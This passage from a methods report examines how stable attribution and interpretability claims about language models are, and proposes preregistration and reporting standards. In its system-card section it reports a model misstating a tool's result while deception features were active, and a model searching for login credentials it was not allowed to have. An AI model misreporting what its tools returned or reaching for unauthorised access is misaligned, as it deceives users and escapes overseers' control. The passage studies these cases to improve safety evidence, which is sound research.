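The *Thought Anchors* method also removes one unit at a time, but it uses KL divergence to measure how much the whole distribution over next tokens changes. Suppose a removal leaves the probability of the token the model wrote at 0.5, but shifts most of the remaining probability from one alternative to another. AttriCoT gives the removed unit a score of zero for that token, while the KL score is large. KL divergence is also never negative, so a step that made a later sentence less likely can rank as highly as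 one that made it more likely.

Wei and colleagues tested the methods on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the log-probability of a later unit fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A larger area is better. The *Thought Anchors* paper specifies a log transform of the KL divergences, but its released code doesn't apply one, so Wei and colleagues tested both versions.

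| Model | AttriCoT | *Thought Anchors*, log | *Thought Anchors*, no log |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 183.3 | 195.6 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 169.5 | 181.8 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 116.1 | 123.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 98.5 | 161.3 |

On Qwen3-8B, AttriCoT leads by 69% if the rival method follows the paper, and by 3% if it follows the code.

Taking logs can change the ranking because it happens before averaging over tokens. Suppose removing step A causes divergences of 4 and 0.01 at the two tokens of a later sentence, and removing step B causes 1 and 1. A ranks first by the plain averages, which are about 2 for A and 1 for B, but B ranks first by the averages of the natural logs, which are about −1.6 for A and 0 for B.

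Wei and colleagues used the stronger version, without logs, on four more datasets. Across all five, AttriCoT was ahead in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, where *Thought Anchors* scored 292.4 and AttriCoT 291.7, a difference well within the standard error.

However, the test favours AttriCoT, as other removal tests favour removal methods. The results are good evidence that AttriCoT predicts how removals affect the text the model wrote, but they don't show that *Thought Anchors* is worse at measuring its own quantity, the change in the whole distribution.

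Neither method can establish that a step was unnecessary. Reasoning models often repeat themselves, and removing one unit at a time misses steps that can substitute for each other. A second version of AttriCoT also removes some pairs of units. If it tests the right pair, both steps receive credit. But with 60 units it tests 60 of the 1,770 possible pairs (about 3%), so it would miss most such cases.

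Pooling also affects the broader finding that models seem to refer back to the question in the middle and later stages of their reasoning. A short question can receive a small share of the total score even if each of its units scores highly. Wei and colleagues saw the return to the question more clearly when they used averages than when they used shares of the total.

AttriCoT measures how written steps affect later text. Wei and colleagues state that they do not examine whether those steps describe the model's internal computation, so a high-scoring step could still inaccurately describe how the model reached its answer.

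### Do a model's stated reasons match its inputs?

An auditor may want to check whether a model's explanation of an answer depends on the same parts of the question as the answer itself. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) ran this check on more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions. They computed attribution scores for each answer and for each of five explanations of it, then measured how similar each explanation's scores were to the answer's.

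They computed attributions with LIME and integrated gradients, and measured similarity with Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings of the scores, and cosine similarity, which compares the scores themselves. The table gives the average results for two Llama models, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset and model | Cosine, LIME | Cosine, integrated gradients | Spearman, LIME | Spearman, integrated gradients |
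|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, 8B | 8.18 | 1.67 | 18.47 | 41.70 |
| ECQA, 3B | 1.65 | 2.25 | 22.28 | 38.72 |
| ARC-Easy, 8B | 14.16 | 1.78 | 12.44 | 46.42 |
| ARC-Easy, 3B | 5.86 | 2.04 | 19.68 | 45.58 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 16.07 | 1.67 | 11.48 | 44.87 |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 8.29 | 1.90 | 18.44 | 41.43 |

On all three datasets, the larger model looks more consistent in two of the four columns and the smaller model in the other two. Changing either the attribution method or the similarity measure reverses the order. Part of the difference between methods could come from the software, because Admoni and colleagues ran LIME and integrated gradients on different software versions of the models, and those versions didn't always give the same answers. The software can't explain the reversals between cosine and Spearman, because both measures compare the same scores.

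The two methods also disagree about individual explanations. For about 10,900 ECQA questions, they ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would give the same figures on average, although Admoni and colleagues call the result "moderate agreement". On these figures, LIME's top-ranked explanation is almost no help in predicting which one integrated gradients ranks first.

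Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to write explanations that scored better. Scores improved mostly under the attribution method used in training. They argue that the models weren't exploiting quirks of that method, because cosine similarity improved even though the training used only Spearman correlation. But both measures compare the same attribution scores, so a quirk in those scores could raise both. The largest relative gain in cosine similarity, 92.8%, was a rise from about 0.011 to 0.021.

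Whatever the settings, the check also doesn't test whether the stated reason is true, because it measures which inputs affected the explanation, not which inputs the explanation mentions. If the word "she" influenced both a model's choice of candidate and its explanation, "I chose this candidate for her experience", the attributions for the two would match well even though the explanation doesn't cite gender. A direct test is to change the candidate's gender and experience separately and see which changes the answer.

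### Claims about refusal

Two studies also try to locate the components that affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) trains a linear probe to predict refusal from a model's internal vectors, then scores each attention head by how its output alone affects the probe's prediction. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) instead learns which heads and neurons to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many. Both use interventions to confirm that the selected components affect refusal.

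Those interventions support claims about influence, but claims about location are harder to compare. Both papers report about 3% of attention heads, but Yin and colleagues looked for heads that work against refusal, while the other team looked for components that support it. The size of each set also depends on an analytic choice, which was a cut-off in one case and the strength of the penalty in the other.

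Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and on normal replies from a general chat dataset, so it could reach a high accuracy by detecting harmful subject matter rather than refusal. Testing it on another set of harmful requests can't show which one it detects, but testing it on harmless requests that the model refuses would help. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

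The formula for scoring heads also adds the probe's constant term to every head. If that constant were −2, a head that contributed nothing would score −2, and a head that pushed towards refusal by 1 would score −1. The ranking would stay the same, but a score's sign would not reliably show which way the head pushes. Intervening on the heads avoids both problems, as long as the claim is only about how the heads affect the model's replies.

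### Attribution graphs in system cards

An attribution graph traces a single output back through a model's learned features. Its nodes are active features and input tokens, and its edges show how much each node directly contributes to later features or to the output. Full graphs are too large to read, so analysts prune them and often group similar features.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features. For display, it keeps the fewest nodes that together carry 80% of the total influence and the fewest edges that together carry 98%. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a 95% cut-off by default and merges features with the same role and name, which typically leaves 30 to 50 groups.

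Pruning features before grouping them can remove features that matter jointly. Suppose 10 features each carry 5% of the influence, 20 carry 1.5% each, and 200 carry 0.1% each. An 80% cut-off keeps the first 30 and drops the other 200. If those 200 all relate to deception, the pruned graph contains no sign of deception, even though they jointly carry 20% of the influence, four times as much as the largest single feature. Grouping them before pruning would have kept them.

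Some findings don't depend on how many features an attribution graph keeps. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoder features that closely match single neurons were common in the graphs' late layers. This held across nine transcoders, whether the graphs kept the top 10, 25 or 100 features per token.

AI developers have used attribution graphs in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had intended to deceive.

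The attribution graph suggested a more benign explanation, in which the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and that result outweighed the tool's output. However, deception features were active after the model had written 491, and a separate method that describes internal activity in words also pointed to deception at that stage. Anthropic concluded that the earlier calculation caused the wrong report, and that the model then recognised the report as misleading.

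This conclusion combines two claims, that the earlier calculation contributed to "491" and that an intention to deceive did not. The graph is reasonable evidence for the first. To assess the second, a reader would need to know what Anthropic pruned and grouped, and whether suppressing the deception features left the answer unchanged. The account of this episode gives a simplified diagram and reports neither.

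The same system card has a stronger example. During training, the model repeatedly calculated that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 but wrote 48. An attribution graph traced "48" to a feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggested that the model had memorised the answer. Anthropic also knew that training had wrongly rewarded 48 on this problem. This evidence doesn't depend on any attribution setting, and it makes the memorisation explanation much more convincing.

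Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, doesn't list attribution graphs among its recurring methods. It uses gradient attribution to find some of the important features, and steering to test what features do. In one test, the model had searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Turning a feature for "unsafe and risky code" up or down reduced this behaviour. The model worked on the task in ordinary ways when the feature was turned down, and refused more often when it was turned up. In some other tests, a moderate increase in such features made the unwanted action more likely, while a larger increase made it less likely.

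Intervention results also depend on the settings an analyst chooses. Two analysts who each tried only one steering strength, but not the same one, could reach opposite conclusions about whether a feature promotes an action.

### What researchers have reanalysed

Direct reanalyses of safety claims under different attribution settings seem rare. The closest example here is by Wei and colleagues, who rewrote the code for *Thought Anchors*, found the discrepancy over the log transform and improved its token matching. But they did this to compare *Thought Anchors* with their own method, not to check the original findings about which reasoning steps matter. Most of the evidence below comes from researchers who varied settings within their own studies.

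| Claim | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier doesn't use a given word | Reduction, baseline and method, with planted words | Failed: some settings missed words the model used |
| AttriCoT predicts removal effects better than *Thought Anchors* | Model, dataset and log transform | Held, apart from one near-tie, but the size of the lead changed |
| One explanation fits the answer better than another | Attribution method | Failed: agreement was about what chance would give |
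| One Llama model explains itself more consistently | Attribution method and similarity measure | Failed: the order reversed |
| Certain components affect refusal | Two studies with different methods and aims | Interventions support influence; no common test of location |
| Neuron-like features are common in late layers | Pruning strength and transcoder | Held |
| A memorised answer led to "48" | No graph settings reported | Untested across settings, but training records agree |
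| Deception did not lead to "491" | No graph settings reported | Untested |

Most of the failed claims are rankings, and one is a claim of non-use. This fits the argument about the four kinds of claim, but eight examples are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample.

### Can other evidence make up for unstable scores?

For claims of influence, unstable attribution scores largely don't matter much if interventions and behavioural tests support the same conclusion. If swapping "she" for "he" changes hiring decisions in a well-designed test, the auditor needed the scores only to find a test worth running, not to confirm its result.

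For other claims, the strength of the reply depends on how independent the evidence is. Suppose three checks each have a 20% chance of supporting a false claim. The chance that all three support it is 0.8% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all fail for the same reason. An attribution graph and a steering experiment that use the same features could both go wrong if an analyst has mislabelled those features. A training record or a change in the model's behaviour is more independent evidence.

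The Claude Mythos Preview study provides partly independent evidence from two analyses. Steering the model towards positive emotions such as calm made destructive actions more likely. The same emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones in transcripts without steering. Anthropic used the same emotion vectors in both analyses, so a mistake about what those vectors represent would affect both. But the agreement makes it less likely that the first result was merely an artifact of steering.

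Agreement between methods is least helpful for claims that a model doesn't use something, because several methods can miss the same backup mechanism. In the "491" case, a useful test of the benign explanation would be to suppress all the known deception features together, at several strengths. If the explanation is right, the model should still write 491, and suppressing the earlier calculation should make 492 more likely. If both predictions held, the benign explanation would have much better support, though deception could still work through features the researchers hadn't identified.

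## What to preregister and what to report

Most of the claims that failed in the previous section depended on settings that an analyst could have picked after seeing the scores. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Researchers put their hypotheses, design and analysis plan in a public, time-stamped record before they know the results. According to *Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration* (Hardwicke and Wagenmakers, 2023), this encourages researchers to make decisions that don't depend on the outcome and lets readers judge how much risk of bias remains.

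A good preregistration plan starts from the claim and derives the settings from it, because registering a setting doesn't make it suitable for the claim. For example, an analyst who registers the L2 norm, which discards sign, for a claim about direction will still answer the wrong question.

### A sample plan

Suppose the company with the complaints classifier wants to publish a claim that the model responds to tone more than to subject matter. The classifier is a BERT-style model, so it saw mask tokens in training. A short plan could read:

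| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In messages the model labels as complaints, tone words push it towards that label more than subject words do |
| Data | One fixed version of the model, and the first 1,000 eligible messages that arrive after registration |
| Word lists | Two annotators separately mark tone and subject words before anyone computes scores; a message is eligible if both find at least one of each |
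| Target | Complaint logit minus other logit |
| Method | Integrated gradients with 200 steps; more steps if the scores miss the difference in output by over 5% |
| Baseline | A mask token in place of every word, with special tokens unchanged |
| Layer | Embeddings, after the first normalisation step |
| Reduction and pooling | Signed sums over dimensions, subtokens and each group of words |
| Measure | Share of messages in which the tone total exceeds the subject total |
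| Cut-off | Supported if the 95% confidence interval is entirely above 55%, failed if it is entirely below, otherwise unresolved |
| Alternatives | Mask or unknown-token baseline; integrated gradients or removal of one word at a time; first or second annotator's list |
| Held-out check | In 200 further messages, neutral rewording of the tone lowers the target more, on average, than a change of subject does |
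| Earlier runs | Every setting tried on older messages, with its result |

The claim is about the direction of the effect, so the plan uses signed sums and excludes norms from the alternatives. It takes gradients after the first normalisation step because taking them earlier may have ruined the summed scores for BERT in the planted-word experiments.

With 1,000 messages, the confidence interval extends about 3 percentage points on either side of the result. A share of 60% would support the claim, 56% would leave it unresolved, and 50% would count as a failure. Without a rule for failure, an analyst who got 50% could still describe the effect as subtle or limited to certain messages.

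The main specification and its alternatives make eight in total. The verdict depends only on the main specification, and the paper reports the results of the other seven whatever they are. If changing the baseline reverses the result, the paper should disclose this wherever it states the claim, including in the abstract.

The plan can also set the size of the experiment. He and colleagues showed that a small pilot can predict how many trials are needed to test a claim about a mechanism, so researchers can register that number with the claim.

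### Interpretability studies with registered rules

For example, in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) registered rules for which results to include and how to interpret them. Researchers who steer a model by adding a vector to its internal activity usually tune the strength in ordinary chat. Pinto tested whether the same strength has the same effect when the model works as an agent with tools.

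Several of Pinto's predictions failed. A registered method for forecasting the difference between chat and agents was wrong on new data, and Pinto published it as refuted. Another prediction required success in all three cases but succeeded in two. Pinto reports a further claim as unanswered because no case arose that could test it. The registered screening rule removed the largest positive result in the study, which came from a model whose output had become incoherent.

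Pinto then checked 56 alternative specifications. The direction of the difference agreed in at least 93% of them for every model and behaviour that passed the screening. However, the size varied up to threefold with the type of curve fitted to the data, so Pinto claims only the direction.

The registration had two faults. One screening rule required the steering vector to beat random vectors, but that check never ran. Also, no code in the project could produce some of the registered outcomes. Researchers can catch both faults by running the analysis on made-up data before registering, with a separate dataset designed to produce each registered outcome.

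Other studies have useful ways of recording what happened to a plan:

- *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as preregistered, post hoc with a rule written before running, exploratory, or pilot. One preregistered gain of 6.4 points missed its threshold of 8.25, and the paper lists the result as unclear.
- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. Two of its seven registered "hard falsifiers", results that would count decisively against a hypothesis, occurred. The researchers also trained models with three extra random seeds and left them unexamined for a later replication.
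- *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) required the new software to reproduce an earlier result before the main experiment could start. An attribution study could similarly require its software to find a planted word.
- Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, the multiverse study of circuits, drafted one abstract for each possible outcome before the main run.

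Preregistered rules can also lead to the opposite of the result researchers hoped for. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of sparse-autoencoder features, reports such a reversal in its subtitle.

A time stamp is only as reliable as the record that holds it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) publishes the time of each rule next to the time of the first result. One rule preceded its result by 12 minutes and another by one minute. The researchers acknowledge that this shows "order, not independence", because they kept the record in their own repository. For one comparison in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), the plan and the results entered the repository together, so nobody can verify which came first. A public registry run by someone else avoids this problem, but it can't show what the researchers had already tried.

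### Vaccaro's template

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for experiments that use language models as participants. Researchers who use it register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings and the rules for handling refusals or unreadable answers. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried.

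Vaccaro supports the proposal with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 specifications, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. They could also have picked three models that agreed and called the result robust.

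The simulation is good evidence that selective reporting could mislead readers, but it doesn't test whether the template prevents this. Some of the variation also reflects real differences, because the specifications included different models and questions, which may produce different amounts of anchoring.

For attribution, the most useful rule is that researchers list every variant of their robustness checks beforehand and report every result afterwards. Results from three planned baselines, all reported, are much better evidence than results from three baselines picked out of six because they agreed.

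### Predict, intervene, validate

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a procedure designed for interpretability. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and register it before generating the test data. They then intervene on the mechanism, with controls and several strengths of intervention. Finally, they test whether the claim still holds under new conditions without changing any settings.

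Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network. On 300 newly trained models, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0% of the true cases. All 393 edits to the weights broke the mechanism as expected, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

The registered thresholds rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses, which is reassuring because thresholds that every hypothesis passes would be useless. But Bugaud could train hundreds of small networks, and nobody can do that with large language models. Researchers who study one large model would have to test the claim on new inputs or tasks instead, which supports a narrower conclusion about that model.

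### Waiting for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Preregistration usually relies on the data not existing yet, but researchers can query an existing language model as often as they like. The paper therefore proposes registering the full procedure and running the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

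They tested this on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the researchers presumed none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days of food diaries had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. They ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. A configuration produced a false effect if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-generated or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

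| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False effects followed by a test on a later model | 23 | 44 |
| Did not recur on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Did not recur in the preregistered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

The rates published for each model and configuration reproduce all of these counts, but they show that the food-diary result is weaker than it looks. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would pick the second day at least 53% of the time in about 31% of runs. A false effect would therefore fail to recur about 69% of the time by chance, close to the observed 72.7%. Across all valid food-diary results, 24% reached the threshold, compared with 27% of those right after a false effect. Most of these effects therefore look like noise, and fresh diaries might have removed many of them even with the same model. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level at which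 Thomas and colleagues say a one-sided test becomes significant.

The peer-review task gives better evidence that some configurations reliably mislead. About 12% of all valid results reached the threshold, compared with 26% of those that followed a false effect, though the protocol still blocked most of them.

The preregistered test used a new model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven false effects from the previous model disappeared, but four configurations that had been harmless on that model produced new ones. Waiting for a new model stops researchers from tuning their analysis to it, but doesn't guarantee that the result will be correct.

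Thomas and colleagues also simulated researchers who tried to game the protocol. Even when these researchers registered the configuration with the strongest false effect, or the one that had worked most often, at least 60% of the effects failed to recur. When only one company's models were eligible, at least 50% failed to recur, though some of those samples were small. The protocol detected real effects about as often as repeating the test on the same model did. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

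The protocol suits attribution claims about language models in general, provided the next model has open weights so that researchers can compute gradients. It can't confirm a claim about one particular model, because the next model may work differently. For such a claim, researchers can instead test on inputs that didn't exist when they registered the plan.

### Objections to preregistration

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and nobody could have preregistered the coset pattern in the group-multiplication networks before someone noticed it. *Rigor in AI* (2025) accepts that preregistration is for research that tests hypotheses and isn't required for research that generates them. Exploration becomes a problem when researchers present its results as if they had predicted them. They can avoid this by exploring one set of inputs, writing down the resulting claim, and testing it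 on another set.

Registration can also make projects longer and more stressful, according to evidence cited in *Reproducibility* (2025), although researchers who have used it generally recommend it. The paper argues that AI venues should require registration, which they did not do when the paper appeared in October 2025.

Another objection is that AI experiments are too cheap and quick for registration to matter. Vaccaro quotes the economists Horton, Filippas and Manning, who argue that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". The problem is worse for attribution because changing the reduction or the pooling rule requires no new model runs, so a researcher could compute every ranking, choose one and register it the same day.

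Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when analyses are easy to run, because researchers can then search through more of them. Disclosing pilot work in the template helps if researchers are honest, and lying in a public record is riskier than leaving something out of a paper. But neither the disclosure nor that risk stops someone determined to cheat. Testing on new data protects better, especially if somebody else chooses the data.

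Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, argues that researchers could still influence their results even if they preregistered perfect plans and followed them perfectly. Journals reward new results, and results often depend on small choices of design and analysis. Researchers who know their field can guess which choices will give a novel answer and register those, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". For example, a drug may look more effective when compared with a sugar pill than with a placebo that imitates its side effects, because participants who feel side effects are more likely to think they are taking the drug. The field will therefore accumulate preregistered studies that contradict one another, even if each team is honest.

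This objection applies strongly to attribution. An analyst who wants tone words to look unimportant doesn't need to try every setting. They can preregister a signed sum, knowing that positive and negative scores can cancel.

A declared grid makes it harder to choose a favourable aggregation, because the analyst must also report the alternatives. Maziarz lists multiverse methods among the more promising remedies. Disputes over what a multiverse should include show that someone could still choose a favourable grid. It would help to require analysts to justify each option by reference to the claim, and to let a critic add options before the analysis runs.

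Preregistration in other fields has a mixed record. Maziarz cites a review of 300 psychology papers in which plans often lacked detail and researchers frequently departed from them without saying so. In a Dutch medical trial, researchers made some decisions without considering alternatives, so they couldn't have registered those decisions in advance. But an analysis of field experiments in economics found that sufficiently detailed plans reduced p-hacking. A template listing the usual attribution choices could help with the problem in the Dutch trial by reminding analysts of decisions their software makes by default.

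### The ten-item checklist

A preregistered plan sets analysts' choices before they see the results, while a checklist covers what they report afterwards. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that attribute a prediction to its input features.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, the input and the output being explained |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, how features are grouped, and how scores are transformed for display |
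| R3 | The baseline or the set of reference examples |
| R4 | What it means for a feature to be absent |
| R5 | The path or sampling method, and the number of steps or samples |
| R6 | Which mathematical properties the method satisfies, such as completeness |
| R7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty |
| R8 | At least one comparison with randomised weights or labels |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
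| R10 | Known problems that could affect the result |

R3 covers the baseline, and R2 covers grouping and display. Under R2, authors report whether they scored subtokens, words or larger groups, and whether they took absolute values, rescaled the scores, applied a cut-off or aggregated them. If earlier papers had followed R2, readers could have seen immediately that "gradient times input" meant a signed sum in one paper and a norm in another.

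R2 doesn't specifically mention the reduction over embedding dimensions, so authors could easily forget it. Even the checklist's own example for an image classifier is incomplete. It includes a blurred baseline with a width of 30 pixels, a path of 200 steps and an integration error below 1%, but its entry for R2 is only "pixel-level attribution". A colour image has three scores per pixel, and the example omits how to combine them and whether to keep their signs.

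The largest omission is how much the conclusions vary with the analysis settings. None of the ten items covers how many settings researchers tried, when they chose the published one, or whether another defensible setting would change the claim. The stability measure in R9 doesn't fill this gap, because it tests small changes to the input under one fixed analysis. Two papers could report all ten items, reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and give readers no sign that either conclusion was fragile.

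Sarpong and Commey also exclude research on circuits and learned features, so the checklist has no items for layers, components or ablations. They describe the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard in the field.

To fill the main gap, authors could list every specification they ran and show which choices change the claim. A small table is enough for eight specifications, but larger grids are harder to display. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, discuss a well-known specification curve whose creators plotted only 250 of its 1,728 specifications because the full figure was unreadable. Linde et al.'s alternative is a decision tree pruned to the most influential choices. Unlike a plot of the estimates alone, the tree shows which choices produced each result.

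### Continuous review

Published papers don't change when someone finds a problem with their settings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes an online platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments, partial results and criticism of published work at any time. Much of this information is now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. The platform would complement peer review, and contributors would build a public record of their reviews.

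The platform would also track which evidence each claim depends on. If a later study overturned an assumption, everyone following a claim based on it would get a warning. Users of *Thought Anchors* could have learned from such a warning that the paper didn't match its code, rather than from a competing paper.

Lan and colleagues expect guidelines to grow out of these discussions. One of their early examples, a guideline for activation patching, is to use several sets of prompts and track how the outcome varies. They want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision and justified by evidence, and they advise against trusting an audit system before researchers have tested it in practice.

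They also warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor". A study could report its target, baseline and pooling rule in full and still use a method that can't answer its question. They therefore want guidelines to be one of many considerations in judging a study.

They reply to the argument that practical success is enough by saying that someone still has to define success and check that the test represents real use. They reply to the worry that standards will restrict creativity by saying that the community should drop any rule nobody can justify. Participation may be a harder problem, because checking other people's work brings little career reward. The platform also has no users yet, so there is no evidence that it would produce better guidelines or catch more errors.

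### A proposal in three tiers

The following scheme is this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. It combines the ideas above and sets requirements according to how people will use a result.

| Use of the result | Requirement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory work | Full disclosure of settings, including those tried and dropped | An hour or two of writing |
| Published claim | A small grid, declared in advance and reported in full | Roughly double the computing, in the sample plan |
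| Safety decision | A preregistered multiverse with held-out tests | Many more runs, new data, independent staff and delay |

For exploratory work, researchers would label the result as exploratory and report the checklist items, plus the layer or component, any ablation, and a list of the other settings they tried. This requires no extra runs, and they could keep the list as they work.

For a published claim, analysts would declare perhaps 8 to 20 specifications that all fit the claim, along with a main specification and a definition of failure. In the sample plan, all eight specifications together need only a little more than twice as much computation as one. Integrated gradients needs 200,000 gradient calculations for each baseline, so two baselines need 400,000. Removing one word at a time adds about 40,000 ordinary model runs if messages average 20 words, and the second annotator's list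 reuses the same scores.

Claims used in safety decisions need more protection, because a mistake can affect people who never read the paper. Researchers would register the plan publicly, and someone outside the team would review the options and choose the held-out inputs. The researchers would report results separately for each estimand, then check the claim with held-out tests that change inputs or components directly. A claim of non-use should get a follow-up test if even one specification suggests use. Mahale's filing rule could be an additional minimum for claims in technical documentation.

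The amount of work in this tier depends mainly on which choices require new runs. In the circuit study, each search for a circuit covered 12 combinations of metric and threshold, so 15,840 specifications needed 1,320 searches. Held-out tests can take more work. The stricter version of the gender audit described earlier would need about 3,000 pairs of applications, which the company would have to write or collect.

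The tier should depend on how people use a result, whatever label the researchers give it. Otherwise, a developer could call an attribution graph exploratory and still cite it as a reason to release a model. Unexpected findings such as the "491" answer have to start as exploratory, but the developer can register a follow-up experiment, such as the earlier suggested suppression test, before running it. If the release can't wait for that experiment, the decision should rest on other evidence.
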